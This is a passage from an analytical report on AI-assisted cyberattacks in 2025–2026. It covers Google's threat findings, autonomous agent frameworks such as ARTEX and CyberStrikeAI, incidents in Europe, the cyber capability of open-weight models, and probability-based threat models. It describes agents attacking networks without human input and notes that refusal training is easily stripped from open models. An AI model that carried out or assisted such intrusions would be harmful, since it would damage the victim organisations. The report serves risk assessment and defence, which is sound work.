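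Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 then described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid username and password bypass the second login check, called two-factor authentication, in a popular tool for managing computer systems.

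Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code contained tutorial-style explanations and a severity rating that the model had apparently made up. CyberScoop reports that Google was confident the model was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos.

These signs are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google's better argument is that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, but language models can often recognise them by comparing what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. A skilled human reviewer could also have found this flaw.

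The May report also described APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google says the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. It is plausible that AI let the group work at a larger scale, but Google does not say how many of the exploits work.

In September, Google reported that a financially motivated attacker had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attacker had compromised an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and agent instructions prepared in advance. The six hours may therefore not include the time spent preparing those instructions. Nobody has published a comparable time for a criminal programmer working without AI.

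Even so, a shorter building time could let attackers break even after fewer targets. In the invented example of the espionage framework, which took 1,000 hours to build, the attackers broke even only after about 11 targets. If it had taken six hours, they would have broken even on the first.

Some attackers also avoid the cost of running the models. Matthews reports that criminals took over companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and up to $1 million in total. These attackers pay almost nothing for the model on each attempt, so even a very low success rate can be profitable. Published comparisons between agents and human testers assume that the attacker pays to run the model.

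In September, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Its short November post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), reported that such attacks had begun and also promoted the company's AI security products. Google has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, but it had the same interest in September. The post also describes attackers using ready-made packages such as PentAGI, mostly to automate separate parts of an intrusion.

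### Do the zero-day counts show the effect of AI?

In the November report, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the annual totals for earlier years.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Per month |
|---|---|---|
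| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| 2026, before August | – | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

August's unusually high count comes from a single month, which is a small sample. If zero-days appear independently at an average rate of 11 a month, the chance of 22 or more in a given month is about 1 in 440, and the chance of at least one such month in eight is about 1 in 56. However, zero-days often appear together because one attack may need several flaws, as in the PaperCut case. If they always came in pairs, the chance of at least one such month in eight would be nearly 1 in 5.

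The rise to 11 a month is smaller but more convincing, because it lasted several months. Seven months at that rate and one at 22 would give 99 zero-days by the end of August, about as many as in all of 2023, the previous record year, so something had probably changed by the middle of 2026.

AI is an obvious possible explanation for the additional zero-days. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. The change in types could become the more useful evidence, because AI would be a better explanation if the additional zero-days were mostly the kind of logic errors that models find easily than if they were the same mixture as before.

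But better detection could also have raised the zero-day count, since defenders use AI too. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. Part of the increase may therefore come from a general rush to find and report flaws, with attackers and defenders sometimes finding the same ones.

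The August figure exceeds the 2025 average of eight by 14, but that difference is not a reliable measure of AI's contribution. It is too high if better detection or chance caused part of the rise, and it could be too low because models may have helped with some of the eight that attackers would once have found by hand.

Investigators often don't know who used a zero-day, let alone how the attacker found it. SecurityWeek reports that Google and others had attributed less than half of the 2025 zero-days to any attacker, most often to spyware companies and Chinese groups. Both were finding zero-days before AI could help much. Hultquist also told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, investigators will soon be able to find evidence that AI played some part in almost every zero-day attack, but that evidence won't show that the attack depended on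 AI.

AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody can yet say how much. The May exploit is one documented case, and Hultquist thought at the time that there were probably several others.

The zero-day counts also can't measure the effect of exploit_agent, because a system that learns from patches produces n-day exploits. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* has a more relevant figure. In the second half of 2025, attackers got into systems on Google Cloud through flaws in third-party software in 44.5 percent of the cases studied, up from 2.9 percent in the first half, and they mainly used known flaws. Crediting AI with this increase calls for caution. It happened a year before Google reported any autonomous pipeline, and one or two widely exploited flaws could account for much of such a large jump in a limited sample of customers.

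### Hundreds of exploits that mostly failed

On October 21, 2026, software makers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably generated them, as Otto reports.

Counting exploits would have greatly overstated AI's effect on attackers' abilities, because much of the code was useless. A beginner who downloads one of these programs will probably fail and may not know why. Defenders also lose time working out which exploits work.

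A low success rate is less reassuring for exploits than for most products because one working exploit is enough and anyone can copy it. If 300 attempts each had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 95 percent. The true figure could be lower because people using the same few models will tend to get the same wrong answer. An attacker who can test exploits privately can easily discard the failures, but each failed attempt on a real website leaves a record in the logs.

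The PHP episode doesn't show how often exploit_agent succeeds. Many of the people who published those exploits may have been researchers, hobbyists or attention seekers who used a chatbot once and never checked the result. A criminal who built a system to produce exploits continuously had more reason to make it work. But the episode is a reason for researchers to measure patch-to-exploit time up to the first exploit that works, since the first one to appear may now be little more than a chatbot's guess.

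## Ready-made attack frameworks in autumn 2026

As far as outsiders know, exploit_agent and the framework behind the 2025 espionage campaign were private software. By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own, because several agentic offensive frameworks were freely available. ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI are among the best known. These frameworks combine a harness with security tools so AI agents can attack systems, and their developers wrote them for authorised testing. Between mid-November and early December, authorities in Brussels, Switzerland, Italy and the UK reported attacks by AI agents.

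### What a package supplies

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that building the framework was the hardest part of the human work in the 2025 campaign. People had to write the agent loop, connect the tools, divide the work among agents and give them a place to record what they found. A ready-made package already contains all of this. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* describes one, DeepSeek Harness, in which a coordinator plans the work and assigns it to five subagents. Their jobs range from gathering information to breaking in and keeping access. ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI work in a similar way, and all four can run on several different AI models, so a user can switch when a cheaper or better one comes out.

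The user still has to choose a target, pay for a model and use whatever access the attack gains. The software around the model can matter a great deal, as it did in the Incalmo experiments, but popular packages aren't necessarily good. Most of the public frameworks Peng and colleagues tested did worse than plain coding agents.

Security testing tools are also useful to criminals because testers and criminals do much the same work. Both look for exposed machines, try known flaws and see how much access a stolen password gives them. Testers have the owner's permission, but the software can't verify whether a user has it. *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Resecurity warned in July that PentAGI and similar agents made it easier to find and exploit flaws. The NCSC had earlier judged it highly likely that such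 tools would give more states and criminals access to AI-enabled intrusion.

Free packages also help defenders. A human penetration test of one to two weeks costs roughly $2,400 to $4,800 at the average US tester's pay, which many small companies can't afford. But a test protects a company only if somebody then fixes the flaws it finds, while an attacker who finds the same flaws can use them immediately.

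### Three operations against Japan

The security company TrendAI analysed three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan and left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. AI played a different part in each operation, which gives a rare chance to compare automated and manual attackers.

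In the first operation, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents. It automated the sequence from reconnaissance to data theft and also produced fake login pages in Japanese. Within a short period in October 2026, it carried out what TrendAI calls validation activity against at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Validation means checking whether a suspected weakness can be exploited, so these organisations were not necessarily breached. The platform wrote a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of evidence. An attacker can use such a report, which a tester would give to a client, as a list of ways to break in.

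A person led the second operation and used a language model to speed up planning and programming. It lasted 24 days in August and September. In one intrusion, the attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password and took land records, commercial records, Windows logins and email data. In the third operation, AI only helped write tools and scripts. The experienced operator had run at least six campaigns since January, mostly against remote-access devices and servers exposed to the internet.

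CyberStrikeAI covered more organisations in less time than the human-led operation seems to have done. But the summary mentions stolen data only in the human-led case, so the evidence of results is stronger there. The operators also had different goals. The second, for example, tried to take over AI services to get cheap computing capacity. TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". It found no sign that the three operations shared an operator and could not tell which models they used.

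### The European Commission

On November 19, the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that it had detected an attack on October 22. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign", according to Cameron's *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (2026). Regnier did not say which tool the attackers used, who they were or what they wanted.

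The link to ARTEX comes from an unnamed EU official. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that the official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, had identified the tool. CERT-EU was in a good position to know, and the claim is plausible, but the Commission has not confirmed it. A week later, Punto Informatico reported it as fact. Even if the claim is true, it gives almost no indication of who was responsible, because anyone can download ARTEX.

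Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the incident disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The length of the disruption is a poor measure of the attackers' ability because the Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission had also disclosed two other incidents earlier in 2026, so getting into its systems did not necessarily take unusual skill.

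A week before the Commission's announcement, the FBI warned that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and critical sectors worldwide. According to the warning, which Martin quotes, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access "in under three hours". The figure describes the faster cases, and it can't be turned into a success rate without the typical time or the number of failed attempts.

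### Switzerland's changing count

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, which has the same English name as the UK's NCSC, published its first notice about such attacks on November 24. It then gave new figures twice in just over a week.

| Account | Attacks | Successful | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, November 24 | No total given | All those known | Organisations and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors |
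| Interview, November 26 | 5 | 4 | Three critical infrastructure operators, two of them breached, and other organisations |
| Press report, December 2 | 10 | 3 | Six cantonal authorities (one breached), an IT provider and an educational institution (both breached), and two financial companies (neither breached) |

The middle row comes from The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), which also reports that the attacks caused no major disruption and that nobody knows who was behind them. The last row comes from Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026).

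The total doubled between the second and third accounts, but the number of successful attacks fell from four to three. The agency may have reclassified a case or changed what it counts, but neither article explains the difference. The success rate fell from 100 percent to 80 and then to 30 in just over a week, probably because organisations are more likely to notice and report attacks that succeeded. Failed attempts tend to surface later, once people know what to look for. These percentages therefore can't be used as p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

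One victim, the University of Lugano, made its case public. In mid-November, attackers took data on about 8,000 users through a flaw in software for creating forms. The university's operations director, Alan Valnegri, told the broadcaster SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network. According to Netzwoche, the logs suggested automation because the attacker had opened all the files at the same time. That is good evidence that no person was clicking through them, but an ordinary script can also open thousands of files at once, so the published details don't show that an AI model made the decisions.

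The Swiss NCSC's advisory *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* also reports that the number of AI agents "accessible via the internet", such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October. This could mean different packages or running copies of the same ones. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one criminal can attack hundreds of organisations with a single package and many packages may go unused.

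### Italy's account

According to The Hacker News, CSIRT Italia, the incident-response team of Italy's national cybersecurity agency (ACN), observed cases first-hand in which AI agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. The agents ran in parallel without human input and adapted within seconds. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) gives the same timeframe in its headline, but neither account gives the number of systems or of organisations that owned them. The systems could be, for example, 200 machines in one company or one machine in each of 200 companies, which would be very different achievements.

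CSIRT Italia reports that the agents combined software flaws, configuration mistakes and stolen logins, choosing among them as they went. If so, they could get into machines that a worm like Slammer would have missed. Slammer spread even faster in 2003, but it used a single flaw in a single product.

### What the NCSC saw in November

The UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. Of these frameworks, ARTEX was receiving the most attention. Some attacks made websites or other online services unavailable, while others gave the attackers a foothold that agents could use for further work.

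The weaknesses were not new and included passwords left in published code, missing or default logins, and badly configured cloud systems. The NCSC also judged that the tools the agents use provide "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Compared with people working without them, however, the frameworks were faster, cheaper to run at scale, more exhaustive in their searches and quicker to learn from failure, which the agency called "an uplift in capability".

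The two phrases are compatible because "no new capability" refers to what the tools can do, while "uplift" refers to what an attacker achieves with a framework that runs them continuously. The attacker has no new way to break into a system but can try many more systems.

The judgement also applies only to the attacks the NCSC had seen. A week later, the agency called the results on Zero Energy a major step change. The attackers of autumn 2026 apparently did not need anything that advanced.

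The NCSC describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later frameworks may be stealthier. CSIRT Italia, however, found that each action by itself looks like normal traffic. Both can be true because opening every file at once, as in Lugano, is unusual even though opening one file is ordinary. A defender who checks each action separately may miss an attack that would be obvious from the number and order of actions.

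### Why September looked different

On September 22, Martin still reported no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate of patching. Two months later, the NCSC said the marked rise it reported had begun in September.

The two reports don't necessarily conflict. The September report set a higher standard, since a marked rise can still be smaller than a record increase in patches. Incidents also take weeks to investigate, so people writing in September could have known about few of that month's attacks. The Commission, for example, detected its attack in October and confirmed it four weeks later. ARTEX had been available only since July, and attackers may have needed time to adopt it.

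AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total number of attacks stays the same. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and go from using AI in 50 of them to using agents in 300, AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold but the total does not change. Investigators may also have become better at recognising agents after the first warnings. The NCSC's published judgement does not include the monthly figures needed to separate these effects. Still, a real increase is the most likely explanation, because Switzerland and Italy reported new cases in the same week as the UK.

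Netzwoche reports that Florian Schütz, who directs the Swiss agency, sees attacks becoming faster and more intense but does not expect an "apocalypse". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK NCSC similarly considers AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

### Whether doing familiar things faster counts

Under the definition of uplift used here, an attacker who does the same thing faster and more cheaply gets better results. Speed can also decide whether an attack succeeds at all. Suppose a security team checks its alerts once every 24 hours and always stops an intruder who is still at work. An intruder who starts at a random time and needs 20 hours has a 17 percent chance (4/24) of finishing before the next check. An agent that needs three hours has an 88 percent chance (21/24), so it succeeds about five times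 as often with the same techniques.

The advantage disappears if defenders react quickly or have already fixed the weakness. A team that responds to every alarm within an hour would stop both intruders, and might stop the noisy agent sooner. The Swiss agency tells companies to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours and to require a second login check on everything reachable from outside. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks good basic security can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

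Ordinary attackers may also have gained because attacks require less skill. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reports the view of Italy's ACN that agents let even loosely organised attackers reach a level of effectiveness and scale that traditional operations can hardly match. This is a stronger claim than that of Britain's NCSC. The NCSC compares the tools with those a typical attacker already has, while the ACN compares the results of a weak group with those of conventional operations. A package could add nothing to an experienced criminal's toolkit and still greatly increase what a beginner can do.

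However, neither agency has published evidence on how much the attackers knew. The user of a free package may be a novice or a professional saving time, and the victim's logs usually look the same in both cases. Tests partly support the ACN's view, since agents given plain instructions solved challenges that almost all human novices had failed. But Schachner and Wachter's student struggled when an older framework could not operate one of its tools.

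The comparison with conventional automation is the hardest to settle. Free scanners already look for default passwords and published flaws, which the Swiss advisory lists among the weaknesses the agents exploit. The advisory describes the agents as working in a fraction of the time a human would need, but scanners are also much faster than humans. Agents probably have an advantage over scanners when they combine several minor weaknesses or try another method after a defence stops them. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the autumn's victims a scanner and a simple script could also have breached.

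The frameworks therefore outperform manual attackers in speed, scale and cost against badly maintained systems, which many organisations have. The autumn cases don't show that the frameworks outperform skilled people against well-defended targets, or that they are good at staying hidden.

### Cheap open-weight models

A free framework still has to be connected to a model. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Attackers who use open-weight models also avoid the kind of monitoring that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign.

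AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rates each open-weight model by the earlier closed model it matches. AISI tested two Chinese models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks including The Last Ones. They lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Model | Closest match on separate tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
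|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | – | Ahead of both open models | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.6, four months older | About level with Opus 4.5 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 |

For $1,000, an attacker could pay for 11 runs with Opus 4.6, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By the formula c/p, DeepSeek would cost less per success than Opus if its success rate was more than about 1/71 of Opus's. The cheaper model suits an attacker looking for easy ways into thousands of networks, but it doesn't help against a network it has no chance of breaching. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and then stalled.

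The best closed models had meanwhile moved well ahead. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the same network in AISI's comparison. Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so if the lag stayed at four to seven months, open models would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because its measurements don't show whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

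That period overlaps with the rise the NCSC reported, but this proves little. ARTEX uses commercial models, according to Martin, and nobody has published a breakdown of the models behind the autumn attacks. Attackers exploiting default passwords would not have needed anything as capable as Mythos Preview.

Before releasing an open-weight model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the model's files can often undo this training easily. Developers could also leave cyberattack material out of the training data, so that the model has less to draw on.

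As a hypothetical example, suppose leaving the material out lowers a model's success rate on single tasks from 90 to 80 percent. If each attempt costs the same, each success becomes only 12.5 percent more expensive (0.9/0.8). But the chance of completing ten such tasks in a row falls from 35 to 11 percent, because every one of them must succeed. The omission could therefore hinder long intrusions more than single-task scores suggest, at least until somebody trains the published model further on the missing material. It would do much less to prevent the attacks reported in autumn 2026, many of which needed only a default password or an unpatched flaw.

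## How threat models turn capability into risk

Leaving cyberattack material out of a model's training data may lower its scores on hacking tests, but analysts can't tell from the scores alone how many attacks this would prevent. Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical have the same limitation. Murray and colleagues object that developers who rely on thresholds never measure the risk itself, so they can't tell how much a safeguard reduces it. To estimate risk, analysts must work out who would use a capability, which obstacle it would remove and how much damage would follow.

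### The arithmetic of an attack chain

Suppose an attack has n stages and fails if any stage fails. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the stages' success probabilities, p1 × p2 × ... × pn. The figures below are invented.

| | Choose a target | Get in | Gain permissions | Spread | Steal data | Whole attack |
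|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 90% | 5% | 80% | 90% | 2.9% |
| AI perfects the choice of target | 100% | 90% | 5% | 80% | 90% | 3.2% |
| AI perfects everything except permissions | 100% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| AI improves only permissions | 90% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 29% |

Perfecting a stage that already works 90 percent of the time raises the overall chance of success by only a ninth. Improving the permissions stage could raise it up to twentyfold. A model could therefore score perfectly on tests of four other stages and still make little difference to the number of successful attacks.

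An agent can also get past an obstacle by trying repeatedly. If each try at a stage independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the stage of gaining permissions, where a single try works 5 percent of the time, ten tries raise the chance of success to 40 percent, which raises the chance for the whole attack from 2.9 to 23 percent. Each try is no more likely to work than before, but the agent can make many of them with little effort.

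Attempts in a real attack are often not independent, because a failure can set off an alarm. If each attempt at a stage has a 5 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 30 percent chance of alerting a security team that ends the attack, an attacker who plans ten attempts has only about a 15 percent chance of getting through the stage. Planning more attempts barely raises that chance.

Stages can also depend on one another, since a company that neglects one part of its security probably neglects others. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of success at each of five stages against half of all companies, and a 10 percent chance at each stage against the other half. The average is 50 percent per stage, and multiplying five of those gives a 3 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. The true figure is 30 percent, almost ten times higher, because the attack succeeds against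 59 percent of the careless companies and almost none of the careful ones.

Analysts can avoid this error by using conditional probabilities, the chance of each stage given that the attacker has got through the earlier ones. In the example, these are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent, which multiply to the correct 30 percent. The probabilities rise because each success makes it more likely that the victim is a careless company.

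### Looking for the expensive stages

Cost can also be an obstacle. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to need a lot of time, money or expertise. The team, from Google DeepMind, proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, and compares this to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

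The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven types of attack to study, such as phishing and zero-day attacks. The next steps are to identify the expensive stages of each type, test models on those stages, and estimate how much a model would lower the cost.

Ten offensive-security specialists at Google studied 13 major attacks, including the Equifax breach and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and estimated what a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each one without AI. The researchers converted working days into costs at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total.

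| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization (preparing the exploit or malicious program) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or sabotage) | 17.6% | 5 |

Removing a single bottleneck has a more limited effect here because costs add up, whereas probabilities multiply. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would cost 36 percent less, and the same budget would pay for 1.6 times as many attacks. Free installation would save 3 percent. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would have to make nearly every stage cheaper, which is a reason to worry more about agents that can run a whole attack than about a tool that is very good at one stage.

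But an average saving can greatly understate the change for particular attackers. A gang in which nobody can write an exploit cannot get past that stage, however much time it spends. An AI that supplies the exploit makes the attack possible for that gang, while it only saves money for a skilled team.

The 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so their costs are a poor guide to the costs of everyday crime. Weaponization costs almost nothing when attackers can get in with a default password, as they did in some of the attacks of autumn 2026.

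Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40 percent of tests of operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6 percent of tests of exploitation. They concluded that existing evaluations paid too little attention to evasion, where AI showed significant potential. Eighteen months later, however, GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploitation than at evasion in Irregular's tests.

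The two sets of tests differ, and Gemini could run only 30 commands per challenge, which would have hurt it most on long tasks. Still, an assessment of which attack stages AI makes cheaper can go out of date within two model generations. The tests also measured success rates, not money or time saved, so inferring savings from the scores still requires judgement.

### Putting numbers on the damage

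Murray and colleagues, in work led by the research organisation SaferAI, try to take that step with explicit estimates. They multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage for each of nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

One scenario involves ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software. To estimate the number of such gangs without AI, the researchers start with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of that size, that 40 percent of those gangs attack small and medium-sized companies, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

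Several of these shares are guesses or come from sources that disagree, and the researchers give a range of 1 to 40 gangs. They think each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the central estimates gives 2,000 attempts a year, while multiplying the low ones gives 75 and the high ones 20,000. The meaning of "attempt" is also uncertain. One published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 160,000 per criminal per year, which the researchers found hard to believe.

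To estimate AI's effect, experts imagined that the gangs had an AI able to solve a particular task from one of two public hacking tests, then estimated each part of the model again. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part. Each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges, discuss them with the others, and then revise them. A computer then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges and multiplying them to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

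Expected damage is the product of four quantities, so two experts who agree that AI raises each one "somewhat" can still be far apart on the total. If AI raises each by 20 percent, expected damage about doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). If it raises each by 50 percent, damage rises about fivefold, and if it doubles each, damage rises sixteenfold.

The researchers accounted for dependence between stages by asking for conditional probabilities. But where either of two techniques would be enough, they used the formula for independent events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). With this formula, two techniques that each work 30 percent of the time give a 51 percent chance that at least one works. If both rely on the same neglected server, the true chance could be as low as 30 percent.

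Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the leading AI of autumn 2025, and it rose most in amateur phishing. Ransomware gangs did better against small companies, but the researchers found no clear sign that AI let them move up to large ones. AI appeared to reduce the damage in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage.

Those two reductions are probably misleading. Language models replaced human experts in eight of the nine scenarios, and their stated reasoning was that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down. The models also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages even where they predicted little change. In the one scenario that both people and language models estimated, the models' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities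 such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the increases in total risk calculated from the two sets of estimates could differ more than tenfold.

In the threat models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk, because more attempts would require more infrastructure and attract the police. This looks doubtful after the autumn of 2026, when the UK's NCSC found that attackers' frameworks were cheaper to run at scale. Agents had made it much cheaper to keep trying than it was when researchers built the models.

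Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Attacks that nobody currently attempts are harder to estimate. If no amateur now attacks uranium-processing plants, for example, the baseline is zero, and no percentage increase can describe the effect of AI making such attacks feasible.

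The researchers see the exercise as a way for experts to find out exactly where they disagree. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), adds that building a model can itself reveal a bottleneck, and points out that the US nuclear regulator also relies on expert estimates. But estimates of cyber risk will need revising far more often than those for reactors, because attackers look for weak points and change their methods when defenders block them.

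### What "highly likely" means

The NCSC's forecasts use the UK government's probability scale, on which "likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) contains forecasts to 2028. The agency's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as public material, so they may include evidence that academic researchers lack, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

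The NCSC published its Annual Review on November 3, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. The ABC News headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), presents such attacks as certain rather than highly likely.

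The chance of at least one such attack can be high even when the risk to any particular organisation is low. Suppose the country has 500 infrastructure operators, each with an independent 0.4 percent (1 in 250) chance of suffering one by 2028. The chance that at least one of them does is 87 percent (1 − 0.996^500), which counts as highly likely.

The scale makes the probability precise, but the event is still vague. If "AI-powered malware" includes any program that a chatbot helped to write, the forecast may come true without anybody noticing. If it means malware that chooses its own next step, the event is much rarer and much more serious. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, reports a different judgement by the NCSC in June 2026, that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale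 across critical infrastructure. A campaign at scale is harder to carry out than a single attack, so the weaker word doesn't mean the agency became more worried between June and November.

ABC News reports that the agency expects AI to enhance and scale existing techniques more than to find new flaws. Only days earlier, governments and companies had been rushing to fix the two PHP flaws that people had found with AI's help. These discoveries are consistent with the agency's forecast if new flaws remain a small part of what attackers use. The Annual Review supports this, since 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

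### An earlier forecast and what followed

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Later that year, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were already using AI to do both. Because the NCSC was confirming its own forecast, its claim is worth comparing with its incident counts.

The NCSC's incident counts have not risen steadily. CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives 204 "nationally significant" incidents for the year to August 2025, and Jarnecki (2025), a commentator at RUSI, notes that the more serious category of "highly significant" incidents rose by 50 percent. But Constantin reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, a fall of 61 percent.

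Neither the rise nor the fall shows whether the forecast was right. The NCSC predicted what AI would add, and testing that requires comparing the actual number of attacks with the number there would have been without AI. Arrests, wars, better defences or a change in how the agency classifies incidents could all move the total in either direction. If AI raised attacks by 20 percent while other causes halved them, the total would fall by 40 percent and the forecast would still be correct. The forecast also covered the two years to January 2026, while the count of 80 ended on August 31, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

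The NCSC's May 2025 forecast for the period to 2027 is easier to check because it predicts specific changes. The NCSC said the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would shorten it further. The PaperCut case fits this prediction but only weakly supports it, because specialists could sometimes work as fast without AI. The NCSC also considered it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would spread to more criminals and states, and the free frameworks of autumn 2026 support that prediction much more strongly.

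Forecasters could make their next judgements easier to test by predicting a value for a specific quantity, such as the median time between a patch's release and the first working exploit.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

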